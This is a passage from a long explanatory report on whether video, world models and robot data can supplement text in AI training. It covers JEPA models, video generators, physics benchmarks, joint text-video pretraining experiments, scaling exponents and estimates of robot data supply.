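There is an obvious way to cheat. If the encoder gives the same output for every clip, the prediction is always right and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to train only the encoder that sees the damaged clip, and make the other a slowly updated copy of it. Another adds a second term to the loss:

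loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty is large when representations bunch together and small when they spread out evenly in all directions, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a model discards. The system, from LeCun's company AMI Labs and several universities, stacks JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The researchers did not tell it which details to keep. In one simulated environment, a controlled dot shares four rooms with a distracting dot that teleports at random. At higher levels, the researchers could still recover the controlled dot's position from the representation, but the distractor's position faded. In a maze with a four-legged "ant", the ant's location remained, but the fast-changing pose of its legs faded.

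The same process can also discard information the model needs. When Zhang and colleagues moved to DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects vary between recordings, the model retained information about the room but not the robot, and its planning performance was zero. This fits the training objective, since a room stays the same from frame to frame and is easy to predict, while the robot arm's movement is predictable only with its commands. The researchers fixed the problem by also training the model to infer the action between two successive states.

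This result is perhaps the most telling one for JEPA as a replacement for text, because it shows that what is predictable can differ from what is important. A JEPA trained on video alone selects what to represent only by how predictable it is. The fix required records of actions, which internet video mostly lacks. The model had always received those records as input, but it tracked the arm only when it was also trained to recover them. Text is filtered differently, because people tend to write down the parts of a scene they care about.

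### V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA

V-JEPA 2 is the best test so far of how much general video helps a robot. Assran and colleagues at Meta trained it in 2025 on a million images as well as the million hours of video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video. They also gave this predictor the arm's movements. The abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* calls these recordings "a small amount of interaction data".

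To control an arm, the researchers gave the system a picture of the desired result. The system generated many short sequences of movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, chose the sequence whose prediction was closest to the goal picture, carried out its first movement, and then repeated the process. On arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, it picked up objects and put them elsewhere in about 65 to 80 percent of attempts, a good result for so little robot data. However, the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked, and multi-step tasks needed pictures of intermediate goals.

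H-JEPA is designed to work without those intermediate pictures. Its top level makes a coarse plan to reach the goal, and the states it predicts become targets for the level below. This repeats down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements. On the ant maze, a single-level model reached the goal in 18 percent of trials, while a three-level model reached it in 73 percent and used less computation for planning.

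Zhang and colleagues also tested possible sources of the improvement separately. When they kept single-level planning and only measured distance to the goal in the three-level model's more abstract representations, success was 21 or 22 percent. A rival hierarchy that split the task into stages but used one representation throughout had a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. Neither the more abstract representations nor the division into stages accounts for the 73 percent alone.

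A November follow-up, *WARP-JEPA* (2026), replaced H-JEPA's slow search for actions with networks that propose them directly. With four levels, it reached 88.7 percent success on the ant maze, and planning took about a thirteenth of the time. But on Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into place, success fell from 63 percent with two levels to 18 percent with three and zero with four. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar drop and attributed it to the short Push-T recordings, which leave little usable training data for a model with many levels.

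H-JEPA learned from recordings of the same kind of simulated task, with every action attached, so the jump from 18 to 73 percent is not evidence about internet video. The paper lists learning from video without actions as future work. The test on real robot recordings compared planned paths with an expert's, without moving a physical arm. H-JEPA followed the expert more closely than two published models built on frozen, pretrained encoders, and needed far less computation. The comparison was uneven, since the published models ran at a different frame rate on only 15 clips, but it gives no sign that broad pretraining was decisive.

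### Veo 3, Genie 4 and Atlas

Systems that generate pixels have had more visible success. They also do different jobs. In June 2026, Fei-Fei Li and World Labs published a classification that separates renderers, which produce images, from simulators, which produce geometry and physical states, and from planners, which produce actions.

Veo 3, Google's video generator, can do some visual tasks it was not trained on. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave it an image and a written instruction for each task. The tasks included tracing the edges in a picture, picking out objects, completing a symmetrical pattern and moving a marker through a maze. The researchers generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored. In five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 produced a correct path within ten tries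 78 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Ten tries is generous, and specialised programs were still better at tasks such as edge detection. The system also includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt before the video model receives it, so some of the reasoning could have happened in text. To check, the researchers gave several of the tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry puzzles from the image. For those tasks, at least, the ability seems to come from the video model.

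Genie 4 lets a user act inside the video. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced it for Google DeepMind on 27 October as a real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. Users can try one action and then another, which makes it a world model in the sense that Sora was not. Only selected testers have access for now, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Google admits that objects and details can drift over time, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, which gives the example of a castle that has grown an extra tower by the time the user walks back to it. In his slides, LeCun lists "world simulators" and "video generation systems" among the things world models should not be, which rules out this whole class of system.

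Atlas is the clearest case of a model learning geometry. World Labs' September announcement, *Atlas* (2026), describes a diffusion model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. A user supplies pictures, each with a position in space, and the model generates the view from any other position. It produced flights high above Stanford's Main Quad from between two and 25 ground-level photographs. Given one photograph of a garden, it invented the nearby buildings, then replaced them with the real ones as the company added photographs of the cottage and the main house. World Labs reports that two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction, and that Atlas beats models specialised for the job.

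That kind of knowledge is hard to get from text. Even a long written description of the Quad rarely specifies where every arch would appear from a given point in the air. Video and photographs do, because views of the same building from two angles constrain its shape. But an empty courtyard shows no forces or collisions, so a model could be excellent at predicting such views and still know little about mechanics.

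Text plays some part in all three generators.

| System | Where text comes in | Other ways to set the task |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, controlling a robot | Nowhere | A picture of the goal |
| H-JEPA | Nowhere | A picture of the goal |
| Veo 3 | Captions in training, written prompts | A starting image |
| Genie 4 | Written prompts, steering by Gemini models | Images, live actions |
| Atlas | Text in pretraining, written prompts for new images | Images, video, camera paths |

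The prompts for Genie 4 come from Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*. Only narrow systems leave out text, and their makers intend to add it eventually. Zhang and colleagues want to link H-JEPA's upper levels to language so that people can describe a goal instead of photographing it. LeCun told Fridman that combining vision with language would eventually be "a winner", but that doing it too early lets language serve as a crutch for weak vision. Experiments with joint training test whether visual data and text help or hurt each other inside one model.

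### Video models and the laws of physics

In 2025, several groups found that models trained on a great deal of video often violated physical laws, which is evidence against the idea that video teaches physics.

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ by filming 66 simple events, such as collisions and pouring liquids, from three angles. They filmed each event twice, because events never repeat exactly, and defined a score of 100 percent as the similarity between the two takes. Then they gave video generators the opening of each event and compared the generated continuations with the real footage. No model reached 30 percent. Sora's videos were the hardest for a language model with vision to tell from real ones, but Sora scored only about 10 percent, so realistic-looking videos were not necessarily physically accurate.

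In VideoPhy-2, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged generated videos of 200 kinds of action. On the harder prompts, only 22 percent of the best model's videos followed both the prompt and physical common sense. Violations of conservation of mass and momentum were especially common.

Neither test shows why the models fail. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2025) came closer to an explanation. The researchers trained video generators on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to known equations, so they could control exactly what each model had seen. Predictions were accurate for speeds and sizes inside the training range and poor outside it, and larger models with more data didn't fix this. In one experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the researchers started a video with a blue ball, the model turned it into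 a square. It had matched the ball to the most similar training example, mostly by colour, instead of applying a rule about motion.

Here text has an advantage that the byte count misses. A textbook gives the conservation of momentum as a law for all speeds, whereas a video shows one collision at one speed. A model trained on footage has to infer the law from examples, and Kang's models evidently settled for something cheaper. (Reading the law doesn't guarantee that a language model can apply it to a scene, of course.)

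These results are from early 2025 or before, and generators have improved quickly since. Veo's maze score rose from 14 to 78 percent within a single model generation, so a score of 30 percent doesn't establish a ceiling. Genie 4's drifting objects are better evidence that the problem persisted into late 2026. A bad video also doesn't prove that a model has learned no physics, since it may predict roughly where a ball should go and still draw it badly.

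Researchers can avoid the drawing problem by testing for surprise. They show a model one possible and one impossible clip, and check whether its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Using this test, Garrido and colleagues at Meta found in 2025 that V-JEPA usually picked out the impossible event, while models that predicted pixels and language models with vision were closer to chance. LeCun cites this as common sense learned from watching. It is the best direct evidence for his side of the pixel dispute. However, on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more realistic scenes that Meta published later that year, most models did little better than chance and people were nearly perfect.

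The field has no agreed way to settle such disputes. Language models have shared benchmarks, but when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public tests for world models, robots, self-driving cars and drones, it found them fragmented. China's Science and Technology Daily reported in December 2026 that some of the people who build the tests also compete in them.

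## What happens when one model learns from text and video together?

Text and video seem to teach partly different things, so a developer might want one model to learn from both. But they might compete for the same parameters, with each making the model worse at the other. They might also have no effect on each other, in which case the developer could just as well train two models. Several groups tested these possibilities in 2026, usually by training small models from scratch and changing one thing at a time.

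The broadest set of experiments is in *Beyond Language Modeling*, which researchers at Meta and New York University published in March. LeCun is one of its senior authors.

### Two objectives in one network

The model learns text in the usual way. For images and video, a separate encoder called SigLIP 2 first turns each frame into 256 visual tokens. The model then learns to remove noise from the numbers in those tokens, using a form of diffusion called flow matching. For each frame, the training program picks a random t between 0 and 1 and mixes the clean numbers with noise:

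mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × clean value

The model receives the mixture and predicts the clean value minus the noise. Suppose the clean value is 10, the noise is 2 and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 4 and the correct prediction is 8. Adding the remaining three-quarters of 8 to the mixture gives 10, the clean value. Generating a frame from pure noise takes 25 steps.

The visual loss is the squared error of these predictions, and training minimises a single sum:

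total loss = text loss + 3 × visual loss

Text and video tokens share the network's attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. In most of the runs, they have separate feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. Training on video without words therefore leaves the text feed-forward layers mostly unchanged, so this design removes some of the interference that the experiments were meant to measure.

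### Raw video does little harm to text, but captions do some

In the main comparison, the researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. They then compared the models' perplexity on text none of them had seen. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 13 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

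The model trained on text and raw video predicted held-out web text slightly better than the text-only model did. Adding captioned images instead gave the worst result, and adding a mixture of video, captioned images and recordings of actions gave a slightly worse result than text alone. On a second test set, which was less similar to the training text, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone, so visual data may make a model's language skills generalize slightly less well.

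The researchers suspected that the wording of the captions was hurting text prediction. They compared three sets of captions with the web text by turning samples of each into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between the averages. Captions found on the web were closest, at 0.196. Captions rewritten by another model were furthest away, at 0.286, and hurt text prediction more. Three sets of captions are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation fits the better result with raw video, which has no captions.

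*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, an August follow-up by an overlapping team, found a less favourable result for video. Its models trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of visual data. Adding video raised text perplexity by 0.052 compared with text alone, and adding natural photographs raised it by 0.075. Similar models in the March experiments had perplexities of around 15, so these increases are half a percent or less. The video in the follow-up also came with text, and the runs were a tenth as long as those in March.

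In the same experiment, training on plain single-colour images lowered text perplexity by 0.211, more than any other visual data did. Because such images can't teach a model anything about English, the improvement must come from some side effect of training on two tasks at once. The slight gain from raw video in March could have the same cause, so it isn't evidence that the model learned something from the footage and applied it to text.

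In the follow-up, the researchers also combined a fixed 50 billion tokens of text with up to 200 billion tokens of image-generation data, so images made up as much as 80 percent of the total. Text scores varied without a clear trend. Adding the same number of captioning tokens lowered them slightly. At least at this scale, a model can train mainly on visual tokens without losing what it learned from a given amount of text.

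### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

To measure how each type of data affects learning from the other, the March team trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same five amounts of image data. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the generated images, but adding images to a fixed amount of text made little difference to text prediction.

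Part of the benefit to vision could be trivial, since image generation tests use written prompts and a model that reads better will follow them better. However, the August follow-up found that text also lowered the visual loss when the model generated images without a prompt. The trend was the same when the researchers replaced the SigLIP 2 encoder with raw pixels. It is unclear why web text helps a model generate images, but the researchers suggest that a model of language captures some structure of the world that images share.

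This asymmetry counts against dropping text. If text improves a model's vision, even a developer who cares only about vision has a reason to keep training on text. The asymmetry also weakens the simplest argument for adding video to a language model, since video barely improves scores on ordinary language tests.

Even when training on one task helps with another overall, the model may not be able to use a specific concept from the first task in the second. The August team tested this with computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. For example, they removed every yellow object from the image-generation examples but left yellow objects in the captions and questions. The model could then answer questions about yellow objects but not draw them. Likewise, a model that had seen a colour only in the image-generation examples could draw it but not answer questions about it. Knowledge of sizes, counts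 and spatial relations carried over somewhat from answering questions to drawing, but hardly at all the other way. Learning to draw a colour still helped later. When the researchers added questions about that colour, the model learned to answer them faster than a model that had never seen it.

Training on data unlike a visual task can also improve a model's performance on it. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images plus 80 billion tokens of video, text or captioned images gave better answers than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

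### Navigation with 1 percent navigation data

The March team then tested whether general training could produce a world model. They gave their model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command in ordinary text, and trained it to generate the next view. Planning towards a goal picture worked much as it did for V-JEPA 2, with 120 sampled two-second sequences of movements.

With a training budget of 100 billion tokens, a model trained half on navigation recordings and half on ordinary video produced better plans than one trained only on navigation recordings. With a budget of 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive when navigation data made up 1 percent, or 2 billion tokens, and larger shares added very little. The model could also follow some commands that were not in its navigation training, such as "get out of the shadow!", though the researchers showed this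 only through selected examples.

This is the paper's best result for people who hope that internet video can replace scarce robot data, and V-JEPA 2 needed similarly little robot data. But the other 99 percent also contained information about actions. As the researchers reduced the navigation recordings, they filled the gap with captioned images and with video clips paired with written descriptions of the physical action in each. Another model had written about 12 million of these descriptions. So the experiment shows that a model needs few *robot* recordings to navigate, but it doesn't show that a model can learn the effects of actions from unlabelled footage. Moving a camera through a scene is also much easier than handling objects, because nothing in the scene has to respond to the robot.

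### How the network divides the work

Separate feed-forward layers split the network evenly between text and vision, but a mixture-of-experts model can learn its own division. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Such models are called sparse because they use only a small share of their parameters at a time. The model the March team studied most closely had 256 experts in each layer, none of them assigned to text or images in advance. It used 16 experts per token, so about 1.5 billion of its 13.5 billion parameters were active at a time.

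After training on 1 trillion tokens, half of them text, the researchers counted how often the router sent each kind of token to each expert. They gave every expert a score:

score = (text rate − image rate) / (text rate + image rate)

An expert's score ranges from −1, if it receives only images, to 1, if it receives only text. The researchers called an expert a text expert if it scored above 0.5, which means the router chose it more than three times as often for text as for images. They called it a vision expert if it scored below −0.5, and multimodal if it scored in between.

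Most experts turned out to be text experts, even though the training method encouraged the router to use all experts equally. The early layers were dominated by them, while later layers had more vision and multimodal experts. The division ran between text and vision rather than between visual tasks. The router used nearly the same experts for describing an image as for generating one, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer. (Whether text and images share concepts in the later layers is a further question, which counts of this kind can't answer.)

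In runs with equal compute, splitting a shared feed-forward layer into one for text and one for vision also cut text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. It fell to 12.49 with SigLIP 2 as the image encoder and a full set of experts, though much of that last drop comes from having more parameters, which helps text-only models too. At the largest budget, a sparse model trained on both kinds of data reached a perplexity of 12.3, compared with 12.0 for one trained on text alone, so a little interference remained.

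### How much visual data would a large model need?

The same paper has a result that could matter a great deal for whether future training is mainly visual. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes, with the smaller ones seeing more data, and found the size that gave the lowest loss. They did this separately for text and for images. If C is compute, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of tokens, the results roughly follow

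N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b = 1

The exponents sum to 1 because compute is proportional to model size (N) times the amount of data (D). For text in ordinary, dense models, the data exponent b was 0.53, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. For images it was 0.63, so data should grow faster than model size.

To compare the two at a given model size N, we can eliminate C. Since C ∝ N^(1/a), the best amount of data is D ∝ N^(b/a).

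Text: D ∝ N^(0.53/0.47) = N^1.13

Images: D ∝ N^(0.63/0.37) = N^1.70

The ratio of image data to text data therefore grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. It is about 14 times as high at 100 billion parameters as at 1 billion (100^0.57), and about 51 times as high at 1 trillion (1,000^0.57). A developer training one dense model on both images and text would have to give it too little visual data or far too much text.

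Sparse models reduce the mismatch. Their exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, so the ratio grows as N^0.34, where N now counts only active parameters. This gives a factor of about 5 at 100 billion parameters and about 10 at 1 trillion. These two factors are not in the paper but come from repeating its calculation with the exponents it gives.

In July, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, by researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reported quite different exponents. For text, b was about 0.35, while for multimodal data it rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as the researchers increased that data's share of the mixture. The following table applies the same calculation to all of these exponents. Only the factors for dense models appear in a paper.

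| Experiment | b for text | b for visual or multimodal data | Growth in relative need, 1 billion to 100 billion parameters | 1 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 14 times | 51 times |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, sparse | 0.59 | 0.64 | 5 times | 10 times |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, 10 multimodal tokens per 100 of text | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.7 times | 0.6 times |
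| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, 30 per 100 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

If the best mixture at 1 billion parameters were half text and half visual data, visual data at 1 trillion parameters would make up 98 percent of the tokens according to the first row, 91 percent according to the second, and between 36 and 62 percent according to the other two. The first row could support a forecast that training will become mainly visual, but that forecast would be hard to defend using the last two.

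Meta's visual exponent is for generating images, while the Tencent models only had to predict the text that accompanied images. Generating an image involves far more detail than predicting text, so it plausibly takes more data. The Tencent models also processed pixels without a pretrained encoder.

Even so, these exponents are too uncertain for long extrapolations. If Meta's two sparse exponents were each off by 0.01, the factor of 10 could be anywhere from 4 to 27. The choice of fitting method can change an exponent by more than that. In a later Tencent paper, two standard ways of fitting the same runs gave text exponents about 0.07 apart, more than the difference between text and images in Meta's sparse models. Meta's comparisons also stop at around 10²¹ operations, tens of millions of times less than the run Epoch AI expected for 2028.

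### What it costs to keep text performance

Adding raw video did not harm text performance when the model saw the same amount of text as the text-only model. But it processed twice as many tokens in total, so it used about twice the compute. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know how much more compute training with video takes to reach the same text loss.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimated how much more compute a model needs to reach the same text loss when multimodal data is added, by fitting curves of text loss against compute for several mixtures. If the multimodal data didn't help the model learn text, adding 10 tokens of it per 100 of text would raise the compute needed by 10 percent. The actual increase was about half that.

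| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute if they taught nothing about text | Estimated extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

These figures imply that compute spent on multimodal data did about half as much for text as compute spent on text itself, falling to 37 percent in the last row. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, arrived at a similar rate with a different method. They fitted a formula in which each kind of data has an exchange rate, and found that a token of captioned-image data was worth 0.44 text tokens for lowering text loss. For web documents with images among the paragraphs, the rate was 0.77. (The formula adds a separate penalty for the shift away from ordinary text.)

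Captioned images and illustrated documents contain words, and any language a model learns from them could come entirely from those words. We therefore can't conclude that images teach a model about half as much language as text does.

### Replacing the images with blanks

In October, the Tencent group separated the effect of images from that of their captions in *More Than Seeing*. At each of six sizes, they trained two models on the same 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens, in the same order. For one model in each pair, they replaced every image patch with identical, meaningless padding, so that it received the same captions as the other model but not the images.

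On ordinary text, the losses of the paired models differed by at most about 0.13 percent, and the average difference was almost zero, so the images did not measurably improve text prediction. Together with the July estimates, this suggests that the words in the multimodal data were what reduced the compute needed. If so, raw video would not reduce it, and a developer who trained on twice as much video as text could need three times the compute of text-only training to reach the same text loss.

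The images did help the model predict the words that came with them. Its loss was higher with blanks than with images, by about 3.4 percent at the smallest compute budget and 8.1 percent at the largest, which was 24 times bigger. The researchers call this difference an anchor gap, because the images tie the text to something outside it. The gap grew roughly as compute to the power 0.256, so ten times the compute widened it by a factor of 1.8. The models got better at using images as they grew, with no sign yet of levelling off.

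As in the July study, training with images also helped with spatial problems posed entirely in words. Across 15 such tests, the largest model scored 44.3 percent after training with images and 39.9 percent after training with blanks. In one test, the model had to list the moves that would stack separate blocks into a given tower. It succeeded in 27.6 percent of attempts after training with images and 21.0 percent after training with blanks. The paired models had read exactly the same words, so this is good evidence that what a model learns from images can help it with text.

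The effect is modest, though. When models were trained with blanks alone, the score rose from 15.1 to 39.9 percent as size increased from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, so most of the spatial ability came from scale and text. The benefit of images also varied irregularly with size, from 3.6 points at 128 million parameters to about 1.2 at 590 and 874 million and 4.4 at 3 billion, with only one training run for each model. During the largest model's training, images helped most steadily with locating objects, following routes and planning moves. They gave little consistent benefit in geometry or in everyday physical reasoning, such as choosing the right material for a job. The result for physical reasoning counts somewhat against the claim that visual data supply the physical common sense that text lacks, though still images are a poor test of that claim.

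### Adding video to a finished language model

Training from scratch is expensive, and developers already have good language models. In October, Meta researchers described in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* how they continued training one of these, Qwen3-1.7B, on web video without captions. They used 7 million clips, each with 16 frames taken five seconds apart, for a total of about 155,000 hours of video and 64.4 billion visual tokens. They then trained both this model and a copy without the video training on the same 3.9 million images with instructions.

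The model trained on video scored 5.1 points higher on average over ten image benchmarks and 2.9 points higher over four video benchmarks. After training on 30 percent of the video, it was already 4.9 points ahead on the image benchmarks and 3.1 points ahead on the video benchmarks. The remaining 70 percent changed the averages by less than half a point.

The gains suggest that the model learned little about motion. It improved more on still images than on video, and its largest gain, 8.2 points, was on reading charts. It gained only 1.5 points on the benchmark that tests fine-grained reasoning about time. A likely explanation is that training on video adapted the language model to visual tokens in general, which it had not been trained on before. That would also explain why the gains levelled off so soon. The researchers say they would need to retrain the model on shuffled frames to find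 out whether frame order mattered.

The levelling off after about 47,000 hours suggests that using the web's billions of hours of video in this way would bring little further improvement. This may not hold for larger models or higher frame rates, which the researchers did not test.

Training the model to predict a written caption of the next frame gave about the same image and video scores as predicting the frame itself, but lowered the average text score by 1.5 points. Predicting a caption of the current frame gave no gain on images. These results are useful to developers because captioning millions of hours of video with another model is costly.

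The video-trained model leads by an average of 0.9 points on the text tests, but both versions did worse than the original model on a set of school mathematics problems. The original Qwen3-1.7B scored 73.4 percent. After the instruction training, the version without video scored 49.9 and the version with video 54.8. The image instructions therefore caused the drop, and the video may have reduced it. However, on another reasoning test, two rounds of instruction training from the same starting point gave scores 11.7 points apart, so an average difference of 0.9 may well be chance.

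### Early or late

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, at the Japanese company Noetra, studied when to add the visual data. They kept the total at 56 billion tokens of text and captioned images and varied only the schedule. The schedules ranged from training on a mixture from the start to finishing all the text first and then training on captioned images alone.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Caption loss | Text loss |
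|---|---|---|
| Mixed from the start | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| Images late, with 22% text in the final phase | 0.90 | 3.16 |
| Images last, with no text in the final phase | 0.87 | 5.85 |

Leaving the images until last gave the best predictions of captions but severely damaged the model's performance on text. Keeping some text in the final phase prevented most of the damage. The advantage of waiting shrank as models grew, with the gap in caption loss between the two extremes falling from 0.159 at 300 million parameters to 0.095 at 1 billion. Liew and colleagues estimated that the gap shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would have a tenth of the gap. The damage to text did not shrink, and lower caption loss didn't reliably lead to better answers to questions about images, so they recommend mixing from the start. The August Meta experiments led to the same recommendation.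 In those experiments, models that were trained on images late relied too much on what they had learned from text, which is close to LeCun's worry that language becomes a crutch.

A final phase of only captions ruined a model's text, while a phase of only video did not. The settings differed in several ways, including the further training on instructions that followed the video, but the difference in results fits the March finding about captions. Training on captions teaches a model to write short image labels, which changes how it predicts words, whereas training on visual tokens doesn't teach it to choose different words.

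In Liew and colleagues' formula, it took about 77 text tokens to lower caption loss as much as one token of captioned-image data. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that text helps vision, because the two results use different measures. Web captions are short and oddly worded, so a model can learn a lot about the world from text without getting better at predicting them.

### What the experiments leave untested

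No experiment so far combines long training on real video, an encoder that owes nothing to language, and a large model.

| Experiment | Visual data | Image encoder | What the model predicts | Active parameters, main or largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Language Modeling* | Video at 1 frame a second, images, navigation | SigLIP 2, frozen | Text and visual tokens | 1.5 billion |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Still images | None | Text only | 3 billion |
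| *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* | Video at 1 frame per 5 seconds | SigLIP, trained further | Visual tokens, then text | 1.7 billion |
| *More Than Seeing* | Still images | None | Text only | 3 billion |
| Liew and colleagues | Still images | SigLIP 2 | Text only | 3.5 billion |

The encoders are a problem because SigLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from images paired with text, so the main model receives visual input already organized partly by how people describe it. When a model trains on "raw" video through such an encoder and its language doesn't get worse, this may be because the visual tokens were already in a form that suits language. The Meta teams also tried raw pixels, and in March these did at least as well as any encoder on text prediction and nearly as well on questions about images, though the generated images were worse. That is encouraging, but raw pixels were a side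 experiment in both papers.

The video was also sampled very sparsely. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor. At one frame a second, the model may see the cup on the table and then the pieces, and at one frame every five seconds it will usually miss the fall. These experiments can show that a model learned about places, objects and the layout of scenes, but they provide almost no evidence on whether video can teach mechanics, which is the main thing its advocates want from it.

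The results could change in either direction with model size. Interference may fade in larger models, which have spare parameters, and images helped most with spatial problems in the largest model tested. But a small error in estimating a trend can become a large one when the trend is extended to a model hundreds of times bigger. The experiments also stop at pretraining or a short round of instruction tuning, without the long reinforcement learning that frontier models now go through. An advantage from visual data might grow or disappear at that stage.

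Perhaps the largest gap is that none of the models learned from sound, touch or force, and that the only recordings of a machine's own actions came from robots driving around.

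## Will robotics supply the data, and do robot models still start from language?

Robots could supply the recordings of touch and object handling that the joint-training experiments lacked. For these recordings to move frontier training away from text, robots would have to produce far more of them than they do now, and developers would have to use them to train general models, not only robot controllers.

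### How much data robots have produced

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), by a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded Ambi Robotics. Goldberg wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest dataset collected by people steering robots remotely held about one year of recordings. At that rate, Goldberg concluded, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as ChatGPT.

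The figure for reading is about right. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, 15 trillion tokens take about 86,000 years to read without a break. But an hour of reading is only about 20,000 tokens, while an hour of robot video is 108,000 tokens at 30 tokens a second and over 900,000 at 256. Counted in tokens, one year of robot video is about 16,000 times smaller than the text at the coarser encoding and 1,900 times smaller at the finer one. (Much of the difference is repetition between frames, so these ratios make the gap look smaller than it is.)

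The 100,000-year figure also depends on collection never speeding up. If the stock of recordings doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in 17 years.

Larger collections already exist. Ambi's machines gathered 200,000 hours of data over about four years while sorting 100 million packages, according to Goldberg. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI said it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of data from people and machines handling real objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The table converts these figures into video tokens, assuming one camera in each case, and adds a hypothetical fleet for comparison.

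| Source | Hours | Years | Tokens at 30 a second | Tokens at 256 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-operation dataset in Goldberg's editorial | 8,800 | 1 | 0.9 billion | 8 billion |
| Ambi's sorting machines | 200,000 | 23 | 22 billion | 184 billion |
| GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 29 billion | 249 billion |
| Invented fleet of 10,000 robots, in one year | 36 million | 4,100 | 3.9 trillion | 33 trillion |
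| Goldberg's target | 876 million | 100,000 | 95 trillion | 807 trillion |

The invented robots each work 12 hours a day, 300 days a year:

10,000 × 12 × 300 = 36 million hours

36 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 30 tokens ≈ 3.9 trillion tokens

If a developer added a year of this footage to the 15.1 trillion text tokens of K2-Horizon's largest model, robot video would make up about a fifth of the total at 30 tokens per second of video, and more than two-thirds at 256. Motor readings would add another 140 tokens a second per robot, or 18 trillion a year for the whole fleet. This assumes each robot has two arms with seven joints each, and logs every joint ten times a second at one token per reading.

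So a fleet of 10,000 robots could, in theory, supply enough data for a frontier training run. GEN-0's dataset is too small for that, since at 30 tokens a second it equals 0.2 percent of K2-Horizon's text.

A model can also learn much more from some hours of robot time than from others. Ambi's figures work out to 500 packages an hour. That data is very good for learning to sort packages, but a model probably learns little about anything else from the two-hundred-thousandth hour. Goldberg makes a similar point about factories, which already run thousands of robots around the clock. Little of their data is saved, partly because a robot that welds the same joint all day produces data with almost no variety.

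### Ways to get more

Remote operation gives the cleanest recordings, since a person chooses every movement and the robot logs it exactly. But it is slow. An operator performs a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it, according to the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Reaching Goldberg's 876 million hours this way would take 438,000 people a working year of 2,000 hours each. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion, not including the robots. That is a huge sum for a robotics company, but large technology companies spend more on data centres. Closing the 100,000-year gap therefore depends on money and priorities as much as on time.

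Simulation is much cheaper and works well for robots that walk or fly. Goldberg argues that it works badly for handling objects because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies across a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

A newer option is to have robots practice in simulations generated by a video model. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between robot controllers' results in the company's world model and their results in the real world. This is useful for choosing between controllers, but it doesn't show that a robot can learn new skills from generated footage. A simulator could rank controllers correctly even if it got the friction wrong for all of them.

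Video of people at work is another possible source of data. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video in total, which looks far too low, since YouTube would add that much in about 13 months at the upload rate LeCun gives. Goldberg thinks the bigger problem is that a flat picture doesn't show exactly where the fingers are in space, and computer vision can't yet work out their positions precisely enough for robots.

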